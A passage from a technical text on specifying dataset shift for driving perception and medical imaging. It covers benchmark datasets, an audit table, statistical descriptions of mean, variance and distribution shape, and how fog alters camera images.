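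*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) contains 600,000 ten-second driving scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. A model receives five seconds of traffic and predicts where the vehicles will go in the next five. In the standard split, the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, while the shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include precipitation. For one ensemble of five models, the average position error was about 30% higher on the shifted scenes than on dry Moscow scenes.

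That figure does not separate the effect of the city from the effect of the weather, but each scene has tags for location, season, precipitation and light, and Malinin and colleagues supply tools for dividing the data in other ways. The tags can also be used to check which conditions the dataset covers. Of the 500,000 scenes in the full training portion, before the standard split removes any, 90% come from Moscow, 57% come from winter and none come from spring. Sleet accounts for 15,210 scenes, or about 42 hours, and there is no tag for fog.

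The motion dataset contains a map and the positions and speeds of road users, as estimated by the fleet's perception software, but no camera images. A researcher can use it to study whether traffic moves differently in sleet, but sleet's effect on the cameras appears only indirectly, for instance as a vehicle missing from the record.

SHIFT, the dataset from Sun and colleagues, comes entirely from CARLA, a driving simulator. They argue that real recordings are mostly too short to capture a change in conditions, so they built 600 sequences in which the weather or light changes gradually. Another 4,250 sequences have fixed conditions, including different densities of vehicles and pedestrians. The fixed rain and fog conditions use these settings:

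| Condition | Cloudiness | Precipitation | Water on the road | Fog density | Fog distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rain | 70 | 20 | 60 | 3 | – |
| Mid rain | 80 | 50 | 80 | 3 | – |
| Heavy rain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| Small fog | 60 | – | – | 30 | 15 |
| Heavy fog | 80 | – | – | 90 | 20 |

These are simulator settings, so a precipitation of 50 means half the simulator's maximum, not a rate in millimetres per hour. To use "heavy fog" in a specification, someone would have to render the scenes and measure the distance at which, for example, a dark car disappears. "Rain" also changes four settings at once, so a low score in heavy rain could come from the raindrops, the darker sky, the wet road or the slight fog.

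In the gradual sequences, the settings change linearly from zero to the mid-rain values, which they reach a fifth of the way through the change, and then linearly to the heavy-rain values. Fog passes through the small-fog values in the same way. Each sequence reaches its extreme halfway through and then returns to the starting condition. The longest sequences last 33 minutes, so even the slowest nightfall takes the sun from directly overhead to below the horizon in about 17 minutes. This is unrealistically fast, but useful for studying how software adapts to change.

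The frequencies are artificial too. The makers drew each fixed sequence's weather from nine equally likely options, two of them foggy, so about 22% of the sequences should have fog. They drew the time of day separately, which makes fog as likely at noon as at dawn.

Models trained in the simulator's clear daylight generally did worse in other conditions, but which condition was hardest depended on the task. In segmentation, the score fell from 83.6 in clear daylight to 62.4 in fog and 54.6 in rain. In object detection, it fell from 46.9 to 41.3 in rain and 21.0 in fog. A developer who chose the worst weather from the segmentation results would test the detector in rain and miss its larger decline in fog. Sun and colleagues found similar relative declines, and the same ranking of methods, in BDD100K. This supports using SHIFT to compare methods, but not to predict a score on a real road.

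A benchmark can also add conditions to real scenes after they are recorded. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, built a toolbox that alters nuScenes, a driving dataset of 1,000 sequences lasting about 20 seconds each. The toolbox adds snow, rain, fog or sunlight, three kinds of sensor noise, or four distortions such as rotation and motion blur. Each of the 11 changes has five strengths. The average precision of one camera-based car detector fell from 29.8 on the original images to 27.3 with sunlight, 18.0 with fog, 17.0 with rain and 2.1 with snow.

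The snow result may reflect the artificial snow as much as the detector. Li and colleagues also chose the strength at random for each test and reported the results together, so a reader can't tell whether fog moderately impaired detection at every strength or ruined it only at the highest ones. The results would be useful in a specification only if they were reported separately for each strength, with the corresponding visibility in metres.

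### Re-splitting existing data along one axis

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) creates most of its shifts without recording new scenes or altering existing ones. It sorts an existing dataset by some property and holds back one end for testing. A characterization function c: S → E gives each scenario in the dataset S a description, which may be a single number. A splitting function f: E → {SEEN, UNSEEN} then uses that description to assign the scenario to one of two parts. Models train and validate on the SEEN part and are tested on the UNSEEN part. To hold out sleet, for example, c would return the type of precipitation and f would send every sleet scenario to UNSEEN.

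They applied the method to about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table gives the average change from the SEEN validation data to the test data for five models that predict the paths of road users. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Test | Property (c) | Scenarios held out (f) | Error in final position | Collision rate |
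|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | Number of road users irrelevant to the car's decisions | The 15% with the most, after removing those road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | Safety relevance to the car | The 15% with the highest scores | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | Layout of the road network | The most distinct groups of layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

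The random split shows that ordinary differences between validation and test data don't fully explain the larger changes. EgoSafeShift caused the smallest increase in position error of the three shifts, but it was the only one that raised the collision rate, so ranking them by position error alone would be a mistake in a safety case.

Sorting data by one property also changes others, so Navarro and colleagues' argument that the induced shift is the only variation, because the format and quality of the data stay fixed, seems too strong. The road layouts held out in Environments are mostly long, straight corridors, where traffic moves faster and crosses less often. BackgroundAgents selects the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and then removes those road users, so it does not measure the effect of crowding. Its collision rate may be lower partly because fewer road users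 remain. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The paper summarizes the results in two scores, "quality" and "stability". Both divide a reference model's error by the tested model's error, so a value above 1 means the tested model did better. Each score is the geometric mean of this ratio over the SEEN and UNSEEN parts, averaged over the error measures. For quality, the reference is a simple model that knows only the car's own past movement. For stability, it is the tested model itself under the random split. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite order, and a weak model can look stable because it has little accuracy to lose. A specification should therefore limit the error under the shift as well as the increase in error.

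Re-splitting a dataset can hold out only conditions that someone recorded and labelled. Navarro and colleagues note that driving datasets of this kind generally lack information on weather and time of day. Shifts is an exception. Its roughly 17,000 sleet scenes would allow the sleet split described above, but no choice of c and f could produce a fog split.

### When an artificial shift is good evidence

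The best argument for artificial shifts is that they can isolate a single cause. If two images are identical except for added fog, any difference in what a detector finds must come from the fog. A comparison between Moscow and Tel Aviv can't do this, because the roads, drivers and weather all differ. Similarly, adding noise to a scan shows how the noise affects a model's output for the same patient, whereas scans from a second hospital also come from different patients. Koh and colleagues built WILDS because artificial shifts were not enough, but they accept that such shifts allow cleaner experiments.

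The argument establishes the effect of the artificial fog. Whether real fog has the same effect is a separate question, which Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested on segmentation models. They trained the models on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and scored them on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on real bad weather from ACDC. Across models, the correlation between the average score on 15 corruptions and the score on real conditions was 0.76. Individual conditions varied widely:

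| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the high average that researchers do not need to photograph real shifts. Their figures for fog and night count against this. With a correlation of 0.35, the artificial fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real fog scores. Artificial frost scores predicted the real fog scores better. All the artificial images had strength 3 out of 5, so scores at another strength might agree better with those for real fog.

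Even for snow, a high correlation means only that models which do well in artificial snow tend to do well in real snow. This can help a developer choose between two models, but a model that scores 60 in artificial snow may not score 60 in real snow. Some of the correlation may also have little to do with weather, because a generally better model would score higher on both sets.

Researchers can sometimes separate causes using real data too, if the data have enough tags. Besides their traffic dataset, Malinin and colleagues published a weather-forecasting dataset in which the test data differ from the training data in both time of year and climate. A single model's typical temperature error on one shifted test set was 2.30 degrees. Adding the missing climates to the training data left the error at 2.30, adding the missing part of the year instead reduced it to 2.04, and adding both reduced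 it to 1.95. Most of the avoidable temperature error therefore came from the time of year. When the same kind of model predicted precipitation type, both additions helped.

An artificial shift is good evidence of which changes a model is sensitive to. It is also useful for comparing models if someone has checked the artificial shift against the real condition. But it is poor evidence of how accurate a model will be in deployment, and it cannot show how often a condition occurs.

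### An audit table

The rows of the audit come from the list of service conditions. It helps to fill in the range in service first, from weather records, traffic counts or hospital logs, so that the dataset's contents don't influence what seems normal. If a dataset has no tag for a condition, the entry should be "not recorded" rather than zero. If the dataset's makers published recording times and places, it may be possible to recover the condition from a nearby weather station's records.

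The last column counts independent episodes rather than frames, because frames from the same foggy morning mostly repeat one another. Artificially corrupted copies of one clip count as one episode for the same reason. If a condition occurs in deployment but not in the data, the developer has to collect examples, exclude the condition from the operational design domain, or state that its effect is unknown.

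In the version below, the driving rows describe the full training portion of Shifts. The second column lists what to enter for your own system, as does the last column wherever a number is needed.

| Condition | Range in service | Range in the data | Independent episodes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Months of planned operation | Winter 57%, autumn 25%, summer 17%, no spring | Number of separate winters, autumns and summers |
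| Sleet | Hours a year; intensity | 3.0% of scenes; intensity not recorded | Number of separate spells of sleet |
| Fog | Hours a year; visibility in metres | Not recorded | Unknown |
| Darkness | Share of operating hours at night and in twilight | Night 34%, twilight 6% | Number of separate nights |
| Location | Planned cities and routes | Moscow 90%, five other places 10% | Six places |
| Scanner model (for a hospital system) | Share of examinations on each model | Share of images from each model | Number of scanners and of hospitals |
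| Next condition on the list | | | |

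## Stating changes in mean, variance and distribution type

An audit shows which conditions a dataset lacks, but many shifts are matters of degree. A dataset can contain plenty of rain but too little heavy rain. To describe such a difference so that others can check it, an engineer chooses a variable, describes its distribution in the training data and in service, and reports any changes in mean, variance or distribution type.

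### The terms

The mean μ is the average value of a variable X. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is easier to interpret because it has the same unit as X. Distribution type describes the rest of the distribution's shape, in particular skew, tail weight and the number of peaks.

Skew is asymmetry, usually measured by E[(X − μ)³]/σ³, where E means "the average of". This measure is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative if the longer tail is on the low side. Tail weight is the amount of probability far from the mean. Statisticians often measure it by excess kurtosis, E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3, which is zero for the normal distribution (the bell curve). Peaks are values around which observations cluster, and two peaks often mean that the data come from two groups.

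Kurtosis is easily misread and can be infinite. Many people take it as a measure of how pointed a distribution is, which *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* calls "not strictly true". The Student t distribution shows how it can be infinite. This distribution resembles a bell curve with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, f, decrease. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Student distribution*, its moments of order r exist only for r < f. With 3 degrees of freedom, it therefore has no finite fourth moment and no finite kurtosis. Kurtosis computed from a sample is still finite, but it tends to grow with the sample size. It is safer to specify tail weight as the share of values beyond a stated limit, or as the degrees of freedom of a fitted t distribution.

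### Which variable to describe

A specification can describe the same fog as a physical quantity, a sensor reading, a set of features inside the model, or an error. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, measured several of these. In an indoor hall, they placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances, from 3 to 44 metres, in front of a car with lidar and radar. They set the fog to a visibility of 6 or 20 metres and the rain to 16 or 98 millimetres per hour, and counted the points each sensor registered on the dummy. The detection threshold was an average of ten points for the lidar and one for the radar.

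A physical quantity such as visibility keeps its meaning when the software changes, but it does not measure how badly fog affects a given car. A standard formula converts visibility into loss of lidar signal, but Weihmayr and colleagues had to cut that loss to about a fifth to match their measurements in artificial fog. The factor may be different outdoors. In their model, fog weakens the lidar signal far more than the radar signal, so a visibility of 20 metres is a large shift for a car that relies on lidar and a small one for a car that relies on radar.

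Sensor readings are available for every frame without labelling, but they can mislead. In the heaviest rain, the radar registered more points than expected at distances up to 15 metres, so a monitor that checked only for missing points would have detected no problem.

A neural network's internal features are the numbers it computes between the input and the output. They reduce an image to perhaps a few hundred values and show changes that the model responds to. However, they have no physical unit, and retraining changes them, so a specification written in features must be rewritten for each new version of the network. Features also omit anything the network has learned to ignore. For example, if an unfamiliar vehicle produces the same features as a familiar one, the features will not shift when it appears.

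Perception error is the quantity most closely tied to safety. *PEM* (2023) describes perception error models, which imitate the mistakes of a car's perception system so that a simulator can test how the rest of the car responds to them. The paper mentions a fatal accident in 2018 whose leading cause was a perception error that the system did not handle adequately. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car drives with two such models, one with a low spread of errors and one with a high spread. However, measuring real errors requires the true positions of road users, and a rise in error is not enough to identify its cause.

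A specification usually needs both a physical quantity to describe the world and a performance measure to show why the change matters. The distance at which a car first detects a pedestrian is a good performance measure because engineers can compare it directly with the car's stopping distance.

### One detector, four distributions

Suppose that this detection distance, D, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres, and that the car needs 50 metres to stop. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A detection at less than 50 metres comes too late. That limit is 3 standard deviations below the mean:

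z = (50 − 80)/10 = −3

P(D < 50) = Φ(−3) = 0.00135

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. About 0.13% of detections, or 1 in 740, come too late.

If the mean falls to 70 metres, the 50-metre limit is only 2 standard deviations below the mean, since (50 − 70)/10 = −2. Φ(−2) is 0.023, so 2.3% of detections come too late. Keeping the mean at 80 metres but raising the standard deviation to 15 metres gives the same result, because (50 − 80)/15 is also −2.

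Now let the mean and standard deviation keep their original values while the distribution type changes to a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom. A t variable T has variance f/(f − 2), which is 3 here, so dividing T by √3 gives a variance of 1. The detection distance becomes

D = 80 + 10T/√3

and it falls below 50 metres when T/√3 is less than −3. With 3 degrees of freedom, the probability has an exact formula. Writing u for t/√3,

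P(T < t) = 1/2 + (1/π)[arctan(u) + u/(1 + u²)]

For u = −3 this is 1/2 − (1.249 + 0.3)/π = 0.0069, so 0.69% of detections are late. That is five times the original share, but an engineer who compared only means and standard deviations would have reported no shift.

The ranking of the four cases depends on the limit. The table gives the share of detections that fall short of three different limits.

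| Distribution of detection distance | Below 60 m | Below 50 m | Below 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 80, standard deviation 10 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Normal, mean 70, standard deviation 10 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Normal, mean 80, standard deviation 15 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 0.38% |
| Rescaled t, mean 80, standard deviation 10 | 2.0% | 0.69% | 0.31% |

The lower mean and the wider spread produce the same number of late detections only when the limit is 50 metres. At a limit of 40 metres, the wider spread produces nearly three times as many as the lower mean. The t distribution produces slightly fewer late detections than the original distribution at 60 metres, but about a hundred times as many at 40. Anyone writing a specification should therefore state the distance limit along with the share of late detections, and repeat the calculation if the car's speed changes.

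These changes also differ in how easy they are to notice in a test. After 100 independent approaches to a pedestrian, the average detection distance has a standard error of about 1 metre, so a fall of 10 metres is unmistakable. The change in type is much harder to notice, because with the t distribution there is a 50% chance that none of the 100 detections comes too late.

A pedestrian whom the car never detects has no detection distance, so the average leaves out the worst failures. If the car misses 0.5% of pedestrians, that alone is almost four times the original 0.13%, and the specification needs a separate line for missed pedestrians. Detection distance also depends on when a pedestrian comes into view. If someone steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead, no detector could have found that person at 80 metres. Recording when each pedestrian first came into view lets an analyst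 distinguish a worse detector from a street with more parked vans.

### What each change calls for

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, so it helps in all three cases, but the reduction in speed needed varies a great deal. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping distances* gives the British guidance for human drivers, which is to drive at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces the Highway Code's typical stopping distances, which include 23 metres at 30 mph, 36 metres at 40 mph and 53 metres at 50 mph. Interpolating between these distances gives the speed at which late detections would return to 0.13%.

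| Change | Required stopping distance | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 48 mph |
| Mean falls to 70 m | 40 m | 42 mph |
| Standard deviation rises to 15 m | 35 m | 39 mph |
| Type changes to the rescaled t | 27 m | 33 mph |

(The speeds are only illustrative, since the Highway Code assumes that a driver reacts in 0.67 seconds. Brake's *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* gives an average of 1.5 seconds, which adds 15 metres at 40 mph. An automated car needs a table based on its own reaction time and brakes.)

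When the mean detection distance falls, the natural response is to reduce speed. Every detection comes about 10 metres later, so the car needs to stop in about 10 metres less. A better sensor could raise the mean again, but a lower speed limit can take effect the same day.

If the spread widens, the operator needs to find out what separates the early detections from the late ones. If half of all approaches had a mean of 91 metres and the other half a mean of 69, each with a standard deviation of 10, the overall standard deviation would be about 15. If a dirty lens explained the difference, the operator could clean the lenses more often, and a car that could tell when its lens was dirty would need to slow down only then. A fleet that always drove at 39 mph would be slower than necessary on the many approaches where it had distance to spare.

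A general speed reduction is a poor response to heavier tails, because most detections in the t distribution are closer to the mean than in the original and the danger comes from a few extreme cases. Engineers should save the recordings of those cases and look for a common cause. A second sensor can also help if it tends to fail on different occasions. In the model of Weihmayr and colleagues, rain weakens the radar signal slightly more than the lidar signal, while fog weakens the lidar signal much more than the radar signal, so the two sensors are likely to perform worst in different weather.

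### Models for location, scale and shape

One mean and one standard deviation for a whole winter would mix clear noons with foggy nights. Ordinary regression solves part of this problem by letting the mean depend on conditions. Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005), in *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*, extended the idea to the rest of the distribution. Their models, known as GAMLSS, have up to four parameters in the standard form: a location μ, a scale σ, and two shape parameters, ν and τ, which often control skew and tail weight. Each has its own equation. In simplified notation, the equation for parameter θₖ is

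gₖ(θₖ) = βₖ + Σⱼ hⱼₖ(xⱼ)

where βₖ is a constant, the xⱼ are conditions such as visibility or time of day, and each h is a straight line or a smooth curve that the software estimates from the data. The function g keeps the parameter within its permitted range. For the scale it is usually a logarithm, which guarantees a positive value.

For the pedestrian detector, a small model of this kind might be

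μ = 80 − 10F

log σ = log 10 + 0.405N

where F is 1 in light fog and 0 otherwise, and N is 1 at night and 0 by day. Fog lowers the mean to 70 metres. Night multiplies the standard deviation by e^0.405, or about 1.5, which raises it to 15 metres. On a foggy night, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation 15, so z is −1.33 and 9.1% of detections come too late. The model makes this prediction even if nobody has recorded a foggy night, because it assumes that fog has the same effect on the mean by day and by night. If recordings exist, the analyst can test that assumption by adding a term for the combination.

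A third equation could let the degrees of freedom of a t distribution, which control its tail weight, depend on fog. Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007), in *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R*, point out that the parameters seldom all need to depend on the conditions. This helps when conditions are rare, because an equation for tail weight needs far more data than one for the mean.

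The scale parameter σ is not always the standard deviation. In the usual form of the t distribution, the standard deviation is σ multiplied by √(f/(f − 2)). The heavy-tailed detector above, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, would have a σ of about 5.8 metres. Specifying that figure as the standard deviation would understate the spread by more than 40%.

Some measurements give only a range. Weihmayr and colleagues placed their dummy at positions mostly 6 metres apart, so if a sensor detected it at 21 metres but not at 27, the limit was somewhere between the two. If the sensor still detected it at 44 metres, the limit was an unknown distance beyond that. The software that Stasinopoulos and Rigby describe accepts intervals, using the model's probability for the whole interval, F(y₂) − F(y₁), in place of the density at a single value. Entering 44 metres as the true limit would bias the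 clear-weather mean downwards and make the fog seem less harmful.

Medical imaging is a good example of why to model the variance. Gardner, Shinohara and colleagues (2025) tested *ComBatLS* on brain scans of 28,619 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They randomly assigned these people to three imaginary hospitals with male-to-female ratios of about 1:1, 1:4 and 4:1, so there were no scanner differences to remove. The usual correction methods still adjust every hospital towards the same variance, even though brain measurements vary by different amounts in men and women. ComBatLS uses GAMLSS to let both the mean and the standard deviation depend on age and sex. The researchers found that it reproduced each person's original percentile more accurately than the other methods did. A difference in variance between two real hospitals can also come from their patients, so a specification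 should compare the hospitals at the same age and sex before attributing the difference to the scanners.

The main weakness of GAMLSS is that the analyst has to choose a family of distributions, and the family limits the shapes that the model can find. Brachem and Kneib (2026), in *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models*, avoid most of this restriction by writing the outcome as

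Y = μ(x) + σ(x)R

where R always has mean 0 and variance 1, but its shape can change with the conditions x. This corresponds exactly to the division into mean, variance and distribution type. In a simulation, the method recovered a shape that changed gradually from skewed to two-peaked. It also predicted 1.18 million daily temperatures in Germany better than a normal model, or a model with one fixed shape, did.

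With the suggested default settings, the shape is flexible over the central 99.994% of the reference distribution, and the tails beyond that are assumed to follow a normal curve. Data can therefore show whether 0.13% or 0.69% of detections are late, but an estimate of one in a million would come from the assumed curve.

Standard GAMLSS also assumes independent observations, so the analyst should enter one detection distance per approach.

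### When quantiles or a mixture serve better

A safety requirement often concerns a single quantile, such as the distance that 99% of detections exceed. In the example, that distance is 56.7 metres originally, 46.7 with the lower mean, 45.1 with the wider spread and 53.8 with the t distribution. Quantile regression estimates the quantile directly as a function of visibility or other conditions, without assuming a family of distributions. It is the simplest tool if the requirement won't change.

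Fitting quantiles separately is less suitable if somebody may later ask about a different limit. As Brachem and Kneib note, such quantiles do not form a single distribution, and they can cross. They might then imply that 99% of detections in dense fog exceed 40 metres but only 95% exceed 38, which is impossible. Extreme quantiles also need a lot of data. With 500 approaches, an estimate of the distance that 99.87% of detections exceed depends almost entirely on the shortest detection distance in the sample.

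A mixture is the better description when the data contain distinct groups. Its density is

f(y) = Σₖ πₖ fₖ(y)

where πₖ is the share of group k and fₖ is the distribution within it. Suppose that 90% of pedestrians wear ordinary clothes and have a mean detection distance of 82 metres, while 10% wear dark clothes and have a mean of 62. Each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8. The overall mean and variance are

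0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 62 = 80

8² + 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 100

so the mean is 80 metres and the standard deviation 10, exactly as in the original example. The share of late detections is 0.9 × Φ(−4) + 0.1 × Φ(−1.5), or 0.67%, which is almost the same as with the t distribution. But the remedy is different. Nearly all the late detections involve people in dark clothes, and the car detects one in 15 of them too late. The developer should improve the detection of dark clothing, and a search for freak events would waste time.

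If 30% of pedestrians wear dark clothes in winter, late detections rise to 2.0%, even though the detector and the late-detection rate within each group stay the same. This is a subpopulation shift of the kind found in WILDS, and the specification can state it with one number, the share of pedestrians in dark clothes.

The two normal curves overlap so much that the combined distribution has one peak and a moderate skew of −0.58, so counting peaks would not have revealed these groups. Conversely, software can fit two normal curves to a single heavy-tailed group and produce components that match no real groups. Pooling recordings from different periods also creates mixtures. Whenever possible, whoever collects the data should record the group itself, here the brightness of the clothing, instead of inferring it from the shape of a histogram.

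### When only the correlation changes

The example has so far used a fixed stopping distance of 50 metres. In reality it varies with speed, tyres and the road surface. Let the stopping distance S follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 5. The car stops in time if the margin D − S is positive. The margin has a mean of 30 metres and a variance of

σ_D² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Dσ_S = 100 + 25 − 100ρ

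where ρ is the correlation between the two distances, which runs from −1 to 1. If the two are jointly normal, the share of detections that come too late is Φ(−30/√(125 − 100ρ)).

| Correlation between detection and stopping distance | Standard deviation of the margin | Detections that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 8.7 m | 0.03% |
| 0 | 11.2 m | 0.36% |
| −0.5 | 13.2 m | 1.2% |

Each distance has the same mean, variance and normal shape in all three rows. A specification that described each distance separately would therefore be identical for all three, even though late detections are more than 40 times as common in the last row as in the first.

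The correlation between detection distance and stopping distance could plausibly be negative or positive. Heavy rain obscures pedestrians and makes the road slippery, which shortens detection distances and lengthens stopping distances, so the correlation is negative. If the car slows down when visibility drops, stopping distances shorten along with detection distances and the correlation becomes positive.

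Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, found that brain scans from different sites differed in how their measurements varied together, as well as in mean and variance. They used 62 measurements of cortical thickness from each of 505 people, scanned at 64 sites. People counted as being from the same site only if their scans shared details such as the scanner model and head coil. A classifier could tell from the measurements whether a scan came from a Siemens machine, with an AUC of 0.89. A standard correction for differences in mean and variance between sites reduced the AUC to 0.66. A further correction for differences in how the measurements vary together reduced it to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve. In a simulation where the sites differed only in how the measurements vary together, correcting the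 means and variances made essentially no difference to the classifier.

A diagnosis can still be correct when the scanner is recognisable. A classifier for Alzheimer's disease had an AUC of 0.78 after correction for mean and variance and 0.79 after correction for joint variation, not a significant difference. However, the training and test sets were random halves of the same pool of sites, so this result provides little evidence about how a model would perform at a hospital outside that pool.

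Estimating correlations also takes a lot of data. There are 1,891 pairs among 62 measurements, and the three largest sites had only 20 to 23 people each. In simulations with 25 people per site and many measurements, correcting for joint variation could make the site easier to recognise. A specification can't list every correlation, so it should focus on the pairs that together determine whether the system fails, such as detection distance and stopping distance.

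### Images with millions of pixels

In a set of one-million-pixel images, each pixel has its own mean and variance, and about 500 billion pairs of pixels could be correlated. No dataset is large enough to estimate all of these separately. Even a complete list would leave out relations among three or more pixels, including much of what makes a shape recognisable.

The common shortcut is to summarise the brightness of all the pixels in an image, which discards their positions. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a street photograph would leave the mean, variance, skew, tail weight and number of peaks of their brightness unchanged, but would make any pedestrians unrecognisable. Two datasets with identical brightness histograms may therefore have very little in common.

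Summary statistics are more reliable for showing that two datasets differ than for showing that they are alike. If the average brightness has halved, the inputs have shifted, but they may also have shifted in some other way when the average is unchanged. In *Dataset Shift*, an MIT lecture, Kellis warns that comparing the means of features can miss the difference between a distribution with one peak and a distribution with two. The lecture suggests more general two-sample tests, or training a classifier to distinguish the datasets. These methods can detect more kinds of difference, but they don't measure how many metres of detection distance a car has lost.

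For a specification, it is better to measure a few properties of each image that affect the task, such as the pedestrian's height in pixels and the contrast between the pedestrian and the background. Each property has one value per pedestrian, so its distribution across the dataset has a mean, a variance and a type. An entry might state that the average contrast falls from 0.35 in the training data to 0.20 in service, that its standard deviation stays at 0.10, and that the share of pedestrians with a contrast below 0.05 rises from 0.1% to 9%. A normal distribution with the new mean and the same standard deviation would put about 7% of pedestrians below 0.05, so the 9% figure also records a change in the lower tail.

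## Specifying fog, sleet and night driving

For fog and darkness, a short calculation converts an outdoor instrument reading into the mean, variance and distribution type of what a camera records. Sleet has no equally simple formula because it coats the sensor as well as filling the air. Few datasets record it as a separate condition.

### How fog changes a single object

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of its path to the camera. They also scatter daylight into that path, which adds a pale veil. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility* uses the term "airlight" for this added light.

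Suppose that each metre of fog removes the same small fraction β of the light passing through it. The transmission t, which is the share of an object's light that survives a distance d, is then

t = exp(−βd)

The fog at a distance s from the camera adds airlight in proportion to β, and the fog in front of it dims that airlight by exp(−βs). Adding up these contributions from 0 to d gives A(1 − t), where A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. If J is the object's brightness in clear air, the camera receives

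I = Jt + A(1 − t)

Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which transmission falls to 5%. Setting exp(−βV) equal to 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 kilometre, so β in fog is at least 0.003 per metre.

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away has a transmission of exp(−1.5), or 0.22. The airlight adds the same amount to the light and dark parts of the object, so the differences between them shrink to 22% of their clear-air size, and the variance falls to 0.22², or 5%. The mean moves towards the colour of the fog. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), if a pedestrian in dark clothes has a mean brightness of 0.20 and the fog has a brightness of 0.80, the pedestrian's mean brightness rises to 0.67. The skew, tail weight and number of peaks of the pedestrian's brightness stay the same,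 because the fog multiplies every value by the same number and adds the same constant.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this equation to add fog to the street scenes of Cityscapes. Their dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has five densities:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Variance left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
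| 600 m | 0.005 | 78% | 61% |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 61% | 37% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 37% | 14% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.2% |

An average visibility can mislead because contrast does not change in proportion to visibility. In steady fog with a visibility of 200 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast. If visibility is 50 metres half the time and 350 metres the other half, the average is still 200 metres, but the object keeps only 5% of its contrast when visibility is 50 metres. A specification should therefore give the distribution of visibility, or at least its median and its lowest tenth.

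### Why a foggy image is a mixture

Transmission depends on distance, so a single image contains many transmissions at once. Suppose that half of the pixels show things 10 metres away and the other half show things 100 metres away. In clear air, both halves have a mean brightness of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres and a brightness of 0.80 changes them as follows:

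| Part of the image | Transmission | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near half | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.074 |
| Far half | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.005 |
| Whole image | – | 0.60 | 0.18 |

This fog lowers the standard deviation of brightness within each half of the image but raises it over the whole image from 0.10 to 0.18, because the halves now have different mean brightness. The histogram now has two peaks instead of one. An engineer who tracked only the standard deviation of whole images could conclude that the fog had made the scene easier to see. A specification should therefore give brightness statistics for a stated kind of object at a stated distance.

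Simulating fog requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) links visible flaws in Foggy Cityscapes to inaccurate distances, and instead uses computer-generated scenes, whose distances are exact. It also notes that datasets commonly record distance from the image plane, whereas fog acts along the line of sight, which is 41% longer for an object 45 degrees to one side. If such an object has a recorded depth of 50 metres and visibility is 100 metres, using the recorded depth gives a transmission of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.12.

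Even with perfect distances, a photograph can be unsuitable for adding fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found that synthetic fog looked unconvincing in sunny scenes, which have stronger contrast and sharper shadows than real foggy scenes. They required an overcast sky and a patch of sky they could use to estimate A, and only 550 of the 3,475 finely annotated images met both conditions.

### Measuring the fog that cars meet

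The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the usual sensor at British weather stations, which fires a xenon strobe and measures how much of the light the air beside it scatters forwards. The readings are reasonably accurate for visibilities from a few tens of metres to a few tens of kilometres, but they apply only to that small volume of air, which is a serious limitation for driving. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), which introduces a driving dataset recorded in bad weather, reports that extreme conditions occur only locally and change very quickly. The test car used to record the dataset carried its own weather station and a road friction sensor, so the measurements came from the same place as the images.

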